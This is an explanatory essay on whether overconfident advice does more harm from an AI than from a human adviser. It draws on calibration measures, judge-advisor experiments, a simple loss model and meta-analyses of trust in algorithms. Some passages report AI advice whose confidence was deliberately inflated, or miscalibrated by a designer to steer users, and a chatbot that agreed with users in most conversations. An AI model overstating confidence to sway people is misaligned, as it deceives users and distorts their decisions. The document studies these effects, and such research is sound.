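# Is overconfidence more harmful in an AI than in a human adviser?

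## Overconfidence, deference and harm from bad advice

An adviser is overconfident when they sound surer than their record justifies. Overconfidence is well known in doctors, forecasters and witnesses, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, show it too. It does harm when it leads someone to act on an answer they should have doubted. The easiest way to ask whether it does more harm in an AI than in a person is to compare two advisers who are equally good and equally overconfident.

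Suppose a woman wants to know whether she can take a cold remedy with her blood-pressure tablets. She could ask a chatbot or a friend who is a doctor. Each would answer "yes, I'm 90% sure", and each is right 70% of the time on such questions. Does the overconfidence harm her equally in both cases?

Equally overconfident advice from a friend and a chatbot does equal harm if the person receiving it treats both answers alike, but she may not. Suppose each adviser claims to be 90% sure and is right 70% of the time, while her own judgment is right 80% of the time, and she follows whichever judgment she thinks is better. She knows that her friend exaggerates, so she reads his 90% as about 75% and keeps her own answer. His overconfidence does her no harm. She believes the chatbot's 90% and drops her own answer, which lowers her chance of being right from 80% to 70%. If she had discounted the chatbot's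 confidence and believed the friend's, the friend's overconfidence would have done the harm instead. If her own judgment were right only 60% of the time, she would do better to follow either adviser, and the exaggeration would do no harm.

### Confidence and accuracy

An adviser's stated confidence, c, is the probability of being right that they express in numbers or words. Their overconfidence is δ = c − q, where q is their true accuracy. For both the friend and the chatbot, it is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

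Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the strict sense, in which the match must hold at every level of confidence, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, answers given at 60% are right 60% of the time, and so on. *When Does Advisor Confidence Improve Decisions?* (Chevrier and Massoni, 2026) requires only that average confidence match average accuracy. Errors can cancel out under this looser test, so someone who is 20 points overconfident on hard questions and 20 points underconfident on an equal number of easy ones passes it.

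Discrimination, a separate quality, is how well an adviser's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones, however confident they are on average. For example, two invented advisers each answer ten questions and get seven right.

| | Confidence on the 7 right answers | Confidence on the 3 wrong answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
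| Adviser A: good discrimination, poor calibration | 93% | 83% | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Adviser B: good calibration, no discrimination | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

If these patterns hold over many questions, a user who notices adviser A's habit can act on the 93% answers, discard the 83% ones and avoid every error. A user who takes the numbers literally will act on an "83%" answer that is certain to be false. Adviser B gives accurate odds but doesn't help the user pick out the three wrong answers. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe a more extreme version of adviser A, who states 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. They point out that poor calibration makes a user misread the confidence score, whereas a score with zero discrimination contains no information.

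A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Adviser A scores 1 and adviser B scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. Yona and colleagues found that published scores for language models answering factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that scores 0.71 and gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct ones.

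Discrimination can even make up for lower accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, built artificial advisers for a task with two possible answers. One was right eight times in ten, and just as often when unsure as when sure. Another was right only six times in ten, but never wrong when sure, and wrong four times in five when unsure. By the researchers' calculation the less accurate adviser carried more information. It is easy to see why: a listener who follows the sure answers and reverses the unsure ones gets nine out of ten. (Pescetelli and Yeung call this property "calibration", as some psychologists do, so the word needs watching from one paper to the next.)

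### Measuring how far advice moves people

Deference is the weight a person gives to an adviser's answer over their own. Psychologists usually measure it with a design called the judge-advisor system. A participant, the "judge", first answers a question alone, then sees advice and answers again. By comparing the two answers, the experimenter can tell whether the advice changed the judge's answer or the judge already agreed with it.

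In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) showed 202 people a photograph of a person and asked them to estimate the person's weight. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier experiment and one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that the number came from other people and some that it came from an algorithm. All then gave a second estimate, and accuracy was rewarded with entry into a $10 raffle.

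The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance from first answer to advice that the judge travels:

weight of advice = (revised answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A judge who first guesses 150 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 155 has moved 5 of the 13 pounds toward the advice, which gives a weight of advice of 5/13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Logg and colleagues set any value outside that range to the nearer limit, so a judge who moved away from the advice counts as having ignored it. When the advice comes from one randomly chosen person, averaging it with one's own guess (a weight of 0.5) is generally the most accurate policy, but people tend to move only 30% to 35% of the way.

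An average of this measure can hide differences in how people respond to advice. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) models judges as either declining advice, adopting it, or compromising between it and their own view. A mean weight of 0.4 could come from everyone moving two-fifths of the way toward the advice, or from two in five people adopting it fully while the rest ignore it. If the advice is bad, the harm is spread across everyone in the first case but concentrated on the people who adopted it in the second.

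Many questions, like the one about the cold remedy, have a yes-or-no answer, so a judge can't move partway toward the advice. Experimenters instead record whether the judge switches answers, or how far their confidence shifts. In Pescetelli and Yeung's task, the judge saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and marked which held more, on a scale from "100% sure left" to "100% sure right". A recorded voice then said either "I'm sure it was on the left" or "I think it was on the left", and the judge marked the scale again.

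The design suits the comparison of human and AI advisers because the experimenter can keep the advice the same and change only whether it is labelled as coming from a person or an algorithm. Any resulting difference in how much weight people give the advice is source-dependent deference. Giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person is called algorithm appreciation, and giving it less weight for that reason is called algorithm aversion.

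### Relying too much and too little

Measuring how much weight people give to advice doesn't show whether they give it too much. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that the traditional definitions depend on outcomes. A person over-relies by accepting advice that turns out wrong and under-relies by rejecting advice that turns out right. Ten of the 22 studies used these definitions. Oddly, a judge who starts with a wrong answer, receives wrong advice and ends with a wrong answer then counts as over-reliant, even if the advice had no effect on them. Another ten studies used a newer scheme that leaves out cases in which the judge and adviser were both right or both wrong to begin with.

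A deeper problem with defining over-reliance by outcomes is that people don't know the outcome when they choose. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a resulting puzzle. In many experiments, a person working with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should follow the AI more. Yet when researchers count the errors, they find that most of the loss comes from people accepting the AI's wrong answers. Under the outcome definition this is over-reliance, which suggests that people should follow the AI less.

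Instead of judging reliance by outcomes, Guo and colleagues compare how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree with how often an ideal reasoner with the same information would. Siding with the AI more often than the ideal reasoner is over-reliance, and siding with it less often is under-reliance. Guo and colleagues then measure the loss in payoffs and split it into the part due to following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the part due to following it on the wrong occasions. This can explain how a person accepts plenty of bad advice and still follows the AI too seldom, if they follow it on the wrong occasions.

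When assessing harm from advice, it is better to judge reliance by the chance of being right than by how things turned out. Over-reliance then means following advice that is less likely to be right than one's own judgment, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is more likely to be right. A woman whose own judgment is right 80% of the time over-relies when she follows an adviser who is right 70% of the time, even on days when the adviser is right. If her own judgment is right 60% of the time, she under-relies when she ignores the same adviser, even on days when the adviser is wrong.

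### What equal overconfidence leaves open

For this comparison, two advisers are equally overconfident when they have the same accuracy and the same gap between confidence and accuracy. Matching the gap alone isn't enough, because an adviser who claims 70% confidence and is right half the time has the same 20-point gap as the chatbot but gives worse advice. Comparing the two would confuse the effects of overconfidence with those of lower accuracy. Strictly, discrimination has to match as well. Adviser A in the table has the same accuracy and average gap as an adviser who says 90% every time, but is far more useful to anyone who learns to interpret A's stated confidence levels.

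Overconfidence in human and AI advisers can be fairly compared because the same measures apply to both. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) define calibration, overconfidence and discrimination in the same way for people and models. They also cite work in which people and models were given the same task. Both tended to be overconfident, and their confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well.

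Even if a chatbot and a friend are equally overconfident, a listener may respond to them differently. She may trust one more from the start, or lose faith in one faster after a mistake. "90% sure" may mean something different to her when it comes from the chatbot, and may influence her more or less. The chatbot may also be giving the same answer to millions of other people.

An adviser's quality doesn't fully determine how people respond to the advice. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 participants worked with seven artificial advisers. The advisers differed in skill, overconfidence and how closely their confidence tracked their answers, according to the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*. Participants misused the advice even when the researchers told them about the adviser's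 qualities and their own, and they did especially badly with the better advisers. So it would be unsafe to assume that two equally overconfident advisers have equal effects, or that telling people the truth about both would make them equal.

### More deference, mistaken deference and costlier overconfidence

Writers on this subject often treat three questions as one, though the answers can differ: whether people defer more to AI than to humans, whether that deference is mistaken, and whether it makes overconfidence more harmful.

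An experiment can settle whether people defer more to AI on a given task by labelling identical advice as coming from an AI or a human and comparing how much weight people give it. This does not show how much weight the advice deserves, though definitions of deference sometimes assume an answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), for instance, describes algorithm aversion as trusting computers less than would be rational and algorithm appreciation as being overly trusting. Under these definitions, any preference for an algorithm's advice counts as a mistake.

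One of Logg and colleagues' own experiments shows why that does not follow. They told 671 people how the advice had been produced. The human advice was the guess of one person picked at random from 314, and the algorithm's advice was based on all 314 guesses. People gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the human's 0.24, but they should have given the pooled guess nearly 1 and a single stranger's guess about 0.5. So although they deferred more to the algorithm, they fell further short of the right weight with it, by 0.66 compared with 0.26 for the human.

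Mistaken deference may do a lot of harm or very little. Guo and colleagues give the extreme case of a person and an AI who are both hopeless at the task. It makes no difference whether the person follows their own judgment or the AI's, so even reliance far from the ideal level does no harm. When the two are about equally good, mistaken reliance does little harm.

The harm from overconfidence is narrower still, because it includes only what changes when the gap between confidence and accuracy widens. Someone who follows a chatbot whatever confidence it expresses may well over-rely on it and be harmed, but raising its overconfidence from 10 points to 20 does her no further harm, since she would have followed it anyway. For someone who listens closely to stated confidence and trusts the chatbot about as much as it deserves, the extra 10 points can change a decision for the worse. For someone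 who starts out trusting machines too little, an inflated "90% sure" may bring her trust closer to what the advice deserves.

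## How misplaced trust turns overconfidence into loss

The harm an overconfident adviser does to someone depends on how far she misjudged him at first, how much his stated confidence sways her, and how good her own judgment is. A simple model illustrates how these factors combine, but its numbers are invented and nobody has fitted it to data.

### A model of following advice

A woman has a yes-or-no question. Her adviser is right with probability q, and she would be right with probability p if she answered alone. She knows p but has to estimate q. Her estimate, v, is

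v = q + e + kδ

Here e is her prior trust error, how far she over- or underestimates the adviser's accuracy when he isn't overconfident. His overconfidence is δ, and her responsiveness, k, is how much her estimate rises for each point of it. Since δ = c − q, v = c + e when k = 1, so she takes his stated confidence at face value, apart from her prior error. If k = 0.5, she discounts half of the exaggeration, and if k = 0, it has no effect on her estimate.

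She follows the adviser when v is greater than p, but she should follow him only when q is greater than p. These rules lead to different choices only when p lies between q and v. In that range, if v is too high, she follows advice worse than her own judgment and loses p − q in accuracy. The woman who was right 80% of the time but believed a chatbot that was right 70% of the time lost 10 percentage points this way. If v is too low, she rejects advice better than her own judgment and loses q − p.

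To get an average loss, suppose p varies evenly across people and questions with density f, so that a narrow band of p contains a share of cases equal to f times its width. Nobody needs to do worse than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, so p can run from 0.5 to 1, and an even spread over that range has a density of 2. The expected loss adds up the cost of every mistaken choice between q and v:

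loss = ∫ (p − q) f dp, from p = q to p = v

= (f/2)(v − q)²

= (f/2)(e + kδ)²

The loss grows with the square of the trust error because a larger error misleads more people, and the additional people lose more than those a smaller error would have misled. The same formula holds when v is below q.

Forecasters have long known this result in another form. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace it to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966. If the thresholds at which people act are spread evenly, the average loss from their bad decisions is proportional to the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the weight on each threshold, which is p in the model, as 2, the same as f here. With f = 2, the loss is (v − q)², which is also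 how much a forecaster worsens their expected Brier score by announcing v when the true probability is q.

Without overconfidence the loss would be (f/2)e². Subtracting this from the full loss leaves the part that overconfidence adds:

added loss = f(ekδ + k²δ²/2)

The first term contains e, so the harm from overconfidence depends on existing errors in trust. If e = 0, a little overconfidence adds almost nothing to the loss. With f = 2 and k = 1, one point adds 0.0001, while ten points add 0.01, a hundred times as much. If people already trust the adviser 5 points too much, the first point of overconfidence adds 0.0011, eleven times what it adds when e = 0.

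### The same overconfidence with different trust

Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time but claims 80%, so q = 0.70 and δ = 0.10, with f still at 2.

| Prior trust error (e) | Responsiveness (k) | Believed accuracy without overconfidence | Believed accuracy with it | Loss without | Loss with | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 | 0.0200 |
| −0.05 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0 |
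| 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

A loss of 0.0225 means 22.5 extra wrong answers per thousand questions. In the first row, p falls between 0.70 and 0.85 in 30% of cases (0.15 × 2). Following the adviser in those cases lowers accuracy by 7.5 percentage points on average, so the overall loss is 0.30 × 7.5 = 2.25 points. Before the adviser exaggerated, the loss was a ninth of that.

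In the second row, people trust the adviser 5 points too little, and 10 points of overconfidence leave the size of the loss unchanged but shift it to different people. It had fallen on people whose own accuracy was between 65% and 70%, who rejected advice better than their own judgment, and it now falls on people between 70% and 75%, who accept advice worse than their own judgment. Five points of overconfidence would have removed the loss. In general, when e is negative, overconfidence reduces the loss as long as δ is less than −2e/k, and reduces it most when δ equals −e/k.

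The last two rows differ only in responsiveness. Someone who believes half of the exaggeration loses a quarter as much as someone who believes all of it.

### When more deference is a mistake

Under the formula, deferring more to one adviser than another causes no loss when greater accuracy warrants it. Suppose a chatbot is right 85% of the time and a friend 70%, and a user knows both figures. If her own chance of being right, p, is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 across questions, she should follow the chatbot on 70% of them and the friend on 40%.

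If the chatbot and the friend are equally accurate, believing one more than the other means she has misjudged at least one of them, but it doesn't show which. She might trust the chatbot the right amount and the friend too little, in which case lowering her trust in the chatbot to match would make her worse off.

For the same users and questions, a given amount of overconfidence does more harm in whichever adviser has the larger value of ek + k²δ/2, and we can't tell which that is from prior trust alone. Suppose she trusts the chatbot 5 points too much but discounts half of its exaggeration (e = 0.05, k = 0.5), while she judges the friend correctly but accepts all of his exaggeration (e = 0, k = 1). When both are 10 points overconfident, she thinks each is right 80% of the time and loses 0.01 with each. She would still lose 0.0025 with the chatbot if it were perfectly calibrated, so its overconfidence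 accounts for only 0.0075 of her loss. The friend's overconfidence accounts for all 0.01, so overconfidence is more harmful in the human in this example, even though she began by trusting the AI too much. We can learn the real values of e and k for each source only from experiments.

### An experiment in which overconfidence helped

Overconfidence can help people who trust too little, in practice as well as in the algebra. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, made an adviser overconfident and found that people did better.

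Participants answered 32 two-choice questions on one of four tasks: naming the period of a painting, naming the American city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in Reddit posts, or judging a person's income from census data. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants who had worked without advice, so it was roughly calibrated, with less confidence on hard questions and more confidence on easy ones.

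In a first round, with 49 to 79 people per task, participants changed their response only about half the time. On the paintings, their accuracy rose from 64% to 76%, but they would have done better by always copying the advice, which the researchers later calculated was right 90% of the time. The researchers used these data to train small neural networks to predict whether a person would respond to advice and by how much. They then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would most improve people's final answers. The change could raise or lower the confidence shown but could not alter which answer the advice favoured. The search produced a version that made the advice look much more confident than its accuracy justified.

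Vodrahalli and colleagues tested this on new participants, 50 per task, who saw either the original advice or the inflated version. Inflation raised participants' accuracy on nearly all the tasks. The gain was larger on the paintings and cities, where the advice was right about 90% of the time, than on the other two tasks, where it was right 78% of the time. They repeated the paintings and cities tasks in Britain, using the formula fitted to Americans. Final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher with inflated advice on the paintings and 1.7 points higher on the cities. The improvement was statistically significant when the American and British data were combined (p = 0.009).

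A smaller test suggests that the benefit may have come simply from getting people to follow advice that was nearly always worth following. A hundred people judged paintings, and some of them saw advice with the same very high confidence on every question, so they couldn't use the confidence to decide when to doubt the advice. Adjusted for differences in people's first answers, this group's accuracy rose by 29 points, compared with 28.5 for the fitted formula and 19 for the original advice. This is weak evidence, though, because each group had only 23 to 28 people.

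The paper also gives a theoretical example, similar to the model above, in which a person overvalues their own answer and follows advice only when its confidence exceeds theirs by at least 10 points, much as if e were −0.10. The best adviser then exaggerates just enough to get the person to follow, except when the advice is too close to a coin toss to be worth following. Vodrahalli and colleagues score the person's final confidence as well as the answer, so exaggeration does some harm in their version by making the person too sure.

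This is good evidence that overconfidence can help, but under favourable conditions. The advice was usually much better than the participants' own judgement, and they were not experts and got no feedback that might have taught them to discount it. Vodrahalli and colleagues report telling participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, when it was 90% accurate on the paintings, so the instructions may have caused some of the distrust there. Every participant's adviser was labelled an AI, so the experiment can't show whether the same exaggeration would have helped more or less coming from a person. The researchers accept that their method can mislead users and do not recommend it for practical use.

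### Later explanations and alternatives

Other researchers have since looked for reasons why calibrated confidence might serve people badly. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment by Cao and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people whether or not the scores were calibrated.

One explanation is that calibration holds on average, and a user may know things that the AI doesn't. A doctor who has examined her patients may be more confident about some than others. Among those she is unsure about, the AI's 80% predictions might come true less often than its 60% predictions, even if both figures are accurate over all patients. To decide well, she would have to trust the 60% predictions more than the 80% ones, which no sensible person would think of doing. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned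 Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that such cases exist even when the AI is perfectly calibrated. Their remedy is "alignment", which requires that an outcome never become less likely as the AI's and the user's confidence in it rise.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested the idea in an online card game with 703 participants. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and could revise the guess after seeing an AI's confidence that the card was red. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three groups, but the researchers chose which cards players saw so that its confidence aligned with the players' own better in some groups than in others. Players whose first guess was wrong switched to the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned groups. Adjusting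 the AI's confidence to suit the worst-aligned group helped by only about 2 points. Calibration therefore doesn't guarantee useful advice, but it doesn't follow that overconfidence would make advice more useful.

In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026), the best policy for a user with an aligned AI is to act on its prediction when its confidence passes a threshold that depends on her own confidence. The model above uses a similar rule, with p as the threshold. The paper proves that alignment makes the right thresholds easier to learn from experience.

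Exaggerating for everyone also has a practical drawback, because some users trust too little and others too much. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose cases with a simulated AI and report their trust in it after each one. When their trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Exaggeration would therefore help when trust is low but do damage when it is high.

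In the model, if half of users have e = +0.05 and half have e = −0.05, average trust is right, but 10 points of overconfidence at k = 1 raise the average loss from 0.0025 to 0.0125. No single level of exaggeration can remove the part of the loss that comes from differences between users. Srinivasan and Thomason instead had the AI give reasons for its answer when a user's trust was low and reasons for doubt when trust was high. In their tests on doctors and on laypeople answering science questions, such adjustments cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Users had to keep reporting their trust, because the researchers couldn't infer it reliably from behaviour.

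Whoever sets the confidence may also want something other than the user's benefit. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) analyses a designer who can miscalibrate predictions slightly to steer a user who takes them at face value. When the designer's payoff depends only on what the user does, the best strategy is to push very high probabilities higher and very low ones lower, and to report those in between honestly. A company that profits when people follow its chatbot would have reason to go well past the −e/k that is best for its users.

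### What the model leaves out

People don't know their own accuracy, p, exactly. If a woman overestimates hers by s, she follows advice only when v exceeds p + s, and her loss becomes (f/2)(e + kδ − s)². Overrating herself has the same effect as undertrusting the adviser. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites some evidence for this pattern, a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to under-rely on AI. If the woman overrates herself by 10 points and takes at face value an adviser who exaggerates by 10 points, the two errors cancel and she loses nothing, whereas an honest adviser would leave her with a loss of 0.01. Correcting people's view of themselves may be a better remedy than matching it with an overconfident adviser. In an experiment in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who had help calibrating their self-confidence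 ended up more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time, and those without that help did not.

The model also treats a user's self-confidence as fixed, but advice can change it. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people judge incomes in three rounds of 40 questions. Participants worked alone, then with an AI whose confidence averaged 80%, then alone again. Their self-confidence moved toward the AI's in the second round and stayed closer to it in the third, though their accuracy did not improve. Feedback on each answer weakened the effect. Before working with the AI, more accurate participants tended to be more confident, but afterwards there was no significant link between accuracy and confidence.

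In the model, this would reduce the adviser's influence. If ten points of exaggeration raise a woman's trust in the chatbot by ten points and her trust in herself by four, her decision to follow it is skewed by only six points. But she may also be more confident on questions she answers alone, and the formula doesn't include the harm from that. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) likewise found that advice from generative AI raised people's confidence in themselves and the AI.

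The formula also simplifies by assuming that p is evenly spread. People often ask for advice because they know little, and if most of them know much less than the adviser, his exaggeration causes less loss than the formula gives. If most are about as good as the adviser or slightly better, it causes more. Flores and colleagues address a similar problem in medicine, where critics objected that the Brier score averages over thresholds no clinician would use. They average only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%.

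Belief probably doesn't rise in a straight line with stated confidence either. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) model the relationship as a curve. They work in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong, and treat a person's belief as a baseline level of trust plus a sensitivity multiplied by the AI's stated confidence. The baseline and sensitivity correspond loosely to e and k, and both changed as participants got feedback.

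The formula also leaves out the stakes, because it counts every wrong answer equally. Suppose that taking an unsafe cold remedy is 19 times as bad as going without a safe one. A woman should then take the remedy only if the chance that it's safe is above 95%. If her adviser says 97% and the truth is 90%, she takes it, and her expected harm is 1.9 units (0.10 × 19), compared with 0.9 if she had gone without. The overstated number harms her even if she has no opinion of her own and the adviser's "yes" is the best guess available. The model would show no loss here, because it includes only whose answer she follows.

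Finally, the model gives each adviser a single accuracy, so it leaves out the loss from trusting the right amount overall but on the wrong questions. That loss can be larger than the loss from trusting the wrong amount overall. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Participants lost very little by following the AI more often than an ideal reasoner would have, and much more by failing to tell which of its answers to accept.

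## Whether people give AI advice more weight than human advice

If people trust an AI more than an equally accurate person, their prior trust error, e, is higher for the AI, so its overconfidence can do them more harm. The results of experiments on whether people do trust AI more seem to conflict, mainly because researchers have compared AI with different kinds of human adviser. People usually give an AI's advice more weight than a stranger's or a fellow student's, but they give it about as much weight as an expert's, or less.

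### Algorithms and strangers

Logg and colleagues coined the term "algorithm appreciation" for people's tendency to give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm, which they found in six experiments. In the photograph experiment described earlier, people gave the advice a weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people. For someone who first guessed 150 pounds and was then advised 163, this would change the final estimate by about two pounds. People's confidence that they were within 10 pounds of the truth also rose more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm, by 8.6 percentage points compared with 4.5.

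People also gave algorithms' advice more weight on more subjective tasks. When 215 people forecast the chart positions of ten pop songs, they gave advice a weight of 0.37 if told it came from an algorithm and 0.21 if told the same advice came from other people. When another 286 people predicted what a stranger would think of a possible date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers, many recruited through a society for the study of judgment and decision-making, to predict the dating result. On average, the researchers expected human advice to get 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice.

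In those three experiments, the human advice was an average of many people's answers. When the human advice came from one other participant instead, people gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.50 and the person's advice a weight of 0.35. Another 52 participants could choose between the two advisers, and 39 chose the algorithm.

People were less likely to choose an algorithm over their own judgment than over another person's. In one experiment, 403 participants estimated where an American state ranked by number of departing air passengers. Before estimating, each chose whose answer would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's answer, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore just be people's confidence in their own judgment. The instructions described the algorithm as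 a sophisticated model built by thoughtful analysts, which probably raised both percentages. None of the participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake. In work often cited as evidence of algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

Professionals were the other exception. Logg and colleagues asked 301 online workers and 70 people who worked in American national security to do the photograph task and make three forecasts, about Tesla's deliveries, sanctions for cyber attacks and the timing of Brexit. The online workers gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from human forecasters, while the professionals gave little weight to either. This made the professionals less accurate. The two groups did about equally well with human advice, but the online workers made better forecasts when the advice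 came from an algorithm.

These results are consistent, but they may not apply to chatbots. The advice was a number, with no reasons or stated confidence. When asked what an algorithm was, about two-thirds of people described a calculation or a step-by-step procedure, which is not how most people would describe a conversation with ChatGPT.

### Three meta-analyses

Meta-analyses on this subject pool the results of many experiments and express the preference for AI or humans as Cohen's d. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If d is 0.27 in favour of AI, the average response to the AI is more favourable than about 61% of the responses to the human.

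Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effects from 163 studies of 82,078 people. They argue that people's preference depends on whether the AI seems more capable than a human at the task and whether the task seems to call for treating them as individuals. People preferred the AI when it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans, by a wider margin (d = −0.50).

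Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effects from 76,142 consumers and found that they preferred humans to AI on average (d = −0.21). Consumers responded worst to AI in areas such as transport and public safety, and better where it improves productivity, as in business.

The American Marketing Association summarises a third meta-analysis in *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*. The analysis separates people who must decide whether to follow advice from bystanders who only evaluate it. The decision-makers preferred human advice, while the bystanders had no significant preference. The decision-makers' preference was weaker when the decision felt remote, for instance because it had little to do with them personally.

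These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an overall average depends on which tasks researchers studied. In the supplement to Qin and colleagues' paper, only about a quarter of the effects come from settings where the AI seemed more capable and personal treatment unnecessary, so averaging all the effects would show a preference for humans. The studies also cover much more than advice, including restaurant robots, driverless cars and software for screening job applicants, and someone who prefers a human waiter may still accept a chatbot's advice about a drug interaction.

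The kind of task helps predict whether people will prefer AI or humans, but results vary a lot even in settings that favour AI. Qin and colleagues estimate that 80% of new studies in such settings would find a d between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find that people prefer humans.

The type of AI also matters, though the meta-analyses differ on how. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots and other AI with a body, whereas Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms. Neither result applies directly to chatbots, which have no body.

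Much of this evidence is also old. Qin and colleagues included no articles from after 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. Zehnle and colleagues found that responses to AI had become less negative over time and that aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. An average over two decades therefore probably understates how much people trust AI now.

### Attitudes and behaviour

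The findings also conflict because some experiments measure what people think of an adviser and others measure whether they follow the advice. Qin and colleagues found that people favoured AI more strongly in their attitudes than in their behaviour. This fits the third meta-analysis, in which people favoured humans only when they had to act.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found a wide gap between the weight people gave to AI advice and to human advice. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant in the same way, and the rest had no discussion. The researchers told people truthfully whether they would be talking to an AI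 or a human.

People rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy than the human adviser (d = 0.92) and its advice as far more convincing (d = 0.91). Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences in giving was statistically significant. People evidently don't always follow advisers they rate highly, so surveys of trust in AI are a poor guide to how much weight people give its advice.

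The experiment is weaker evidence that people give AI and human advice equal weight. When the advisers suggested an amount, the chatbot averaged £36.70 and the humans £35.90, so following either would have led to a similar donation. There is also no correct amount to donate, and many people may have made up their minds beforehand. The chatbot's high ratings may be due as much to how much it wrote and how often it agreed with people as to the AI label. It wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human, and endorsed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans.

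### Chatbots, peers and experts

The best evidence on how much weight people give to a chatbot's factual advice comes from judge-advisor experiments. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) gave 118 students at Berkeley multiple-choice questions on 25 academic subjects. The students put a probability on each option, saw an answer produced by GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, and then revised their probabilities. Some read that the answer came from an "AI chatbot" and others that it came from an "expert".

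Labelling the advice as a chatbot's or an expert's made no significant difference to how much weight students gave it. For answers without a written justification, they gave the chatbot 0.03 more weight than the expert, with a margin of error of about 0.12 either way. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as the 0.12 that Logg and colleagues found in matchmaking. Students did give advice about 6 percentage points more weight on topics they felt uncomfortable with, and those who had used chatbots before gave more weight to advice labelled as a chatbot's.

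Whether people give AI advice more weight than human advice depends on who the human adviser is. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) therefore goes too far in concluding from earlier research that people use advice the same way whether the adviser is artificial or human.

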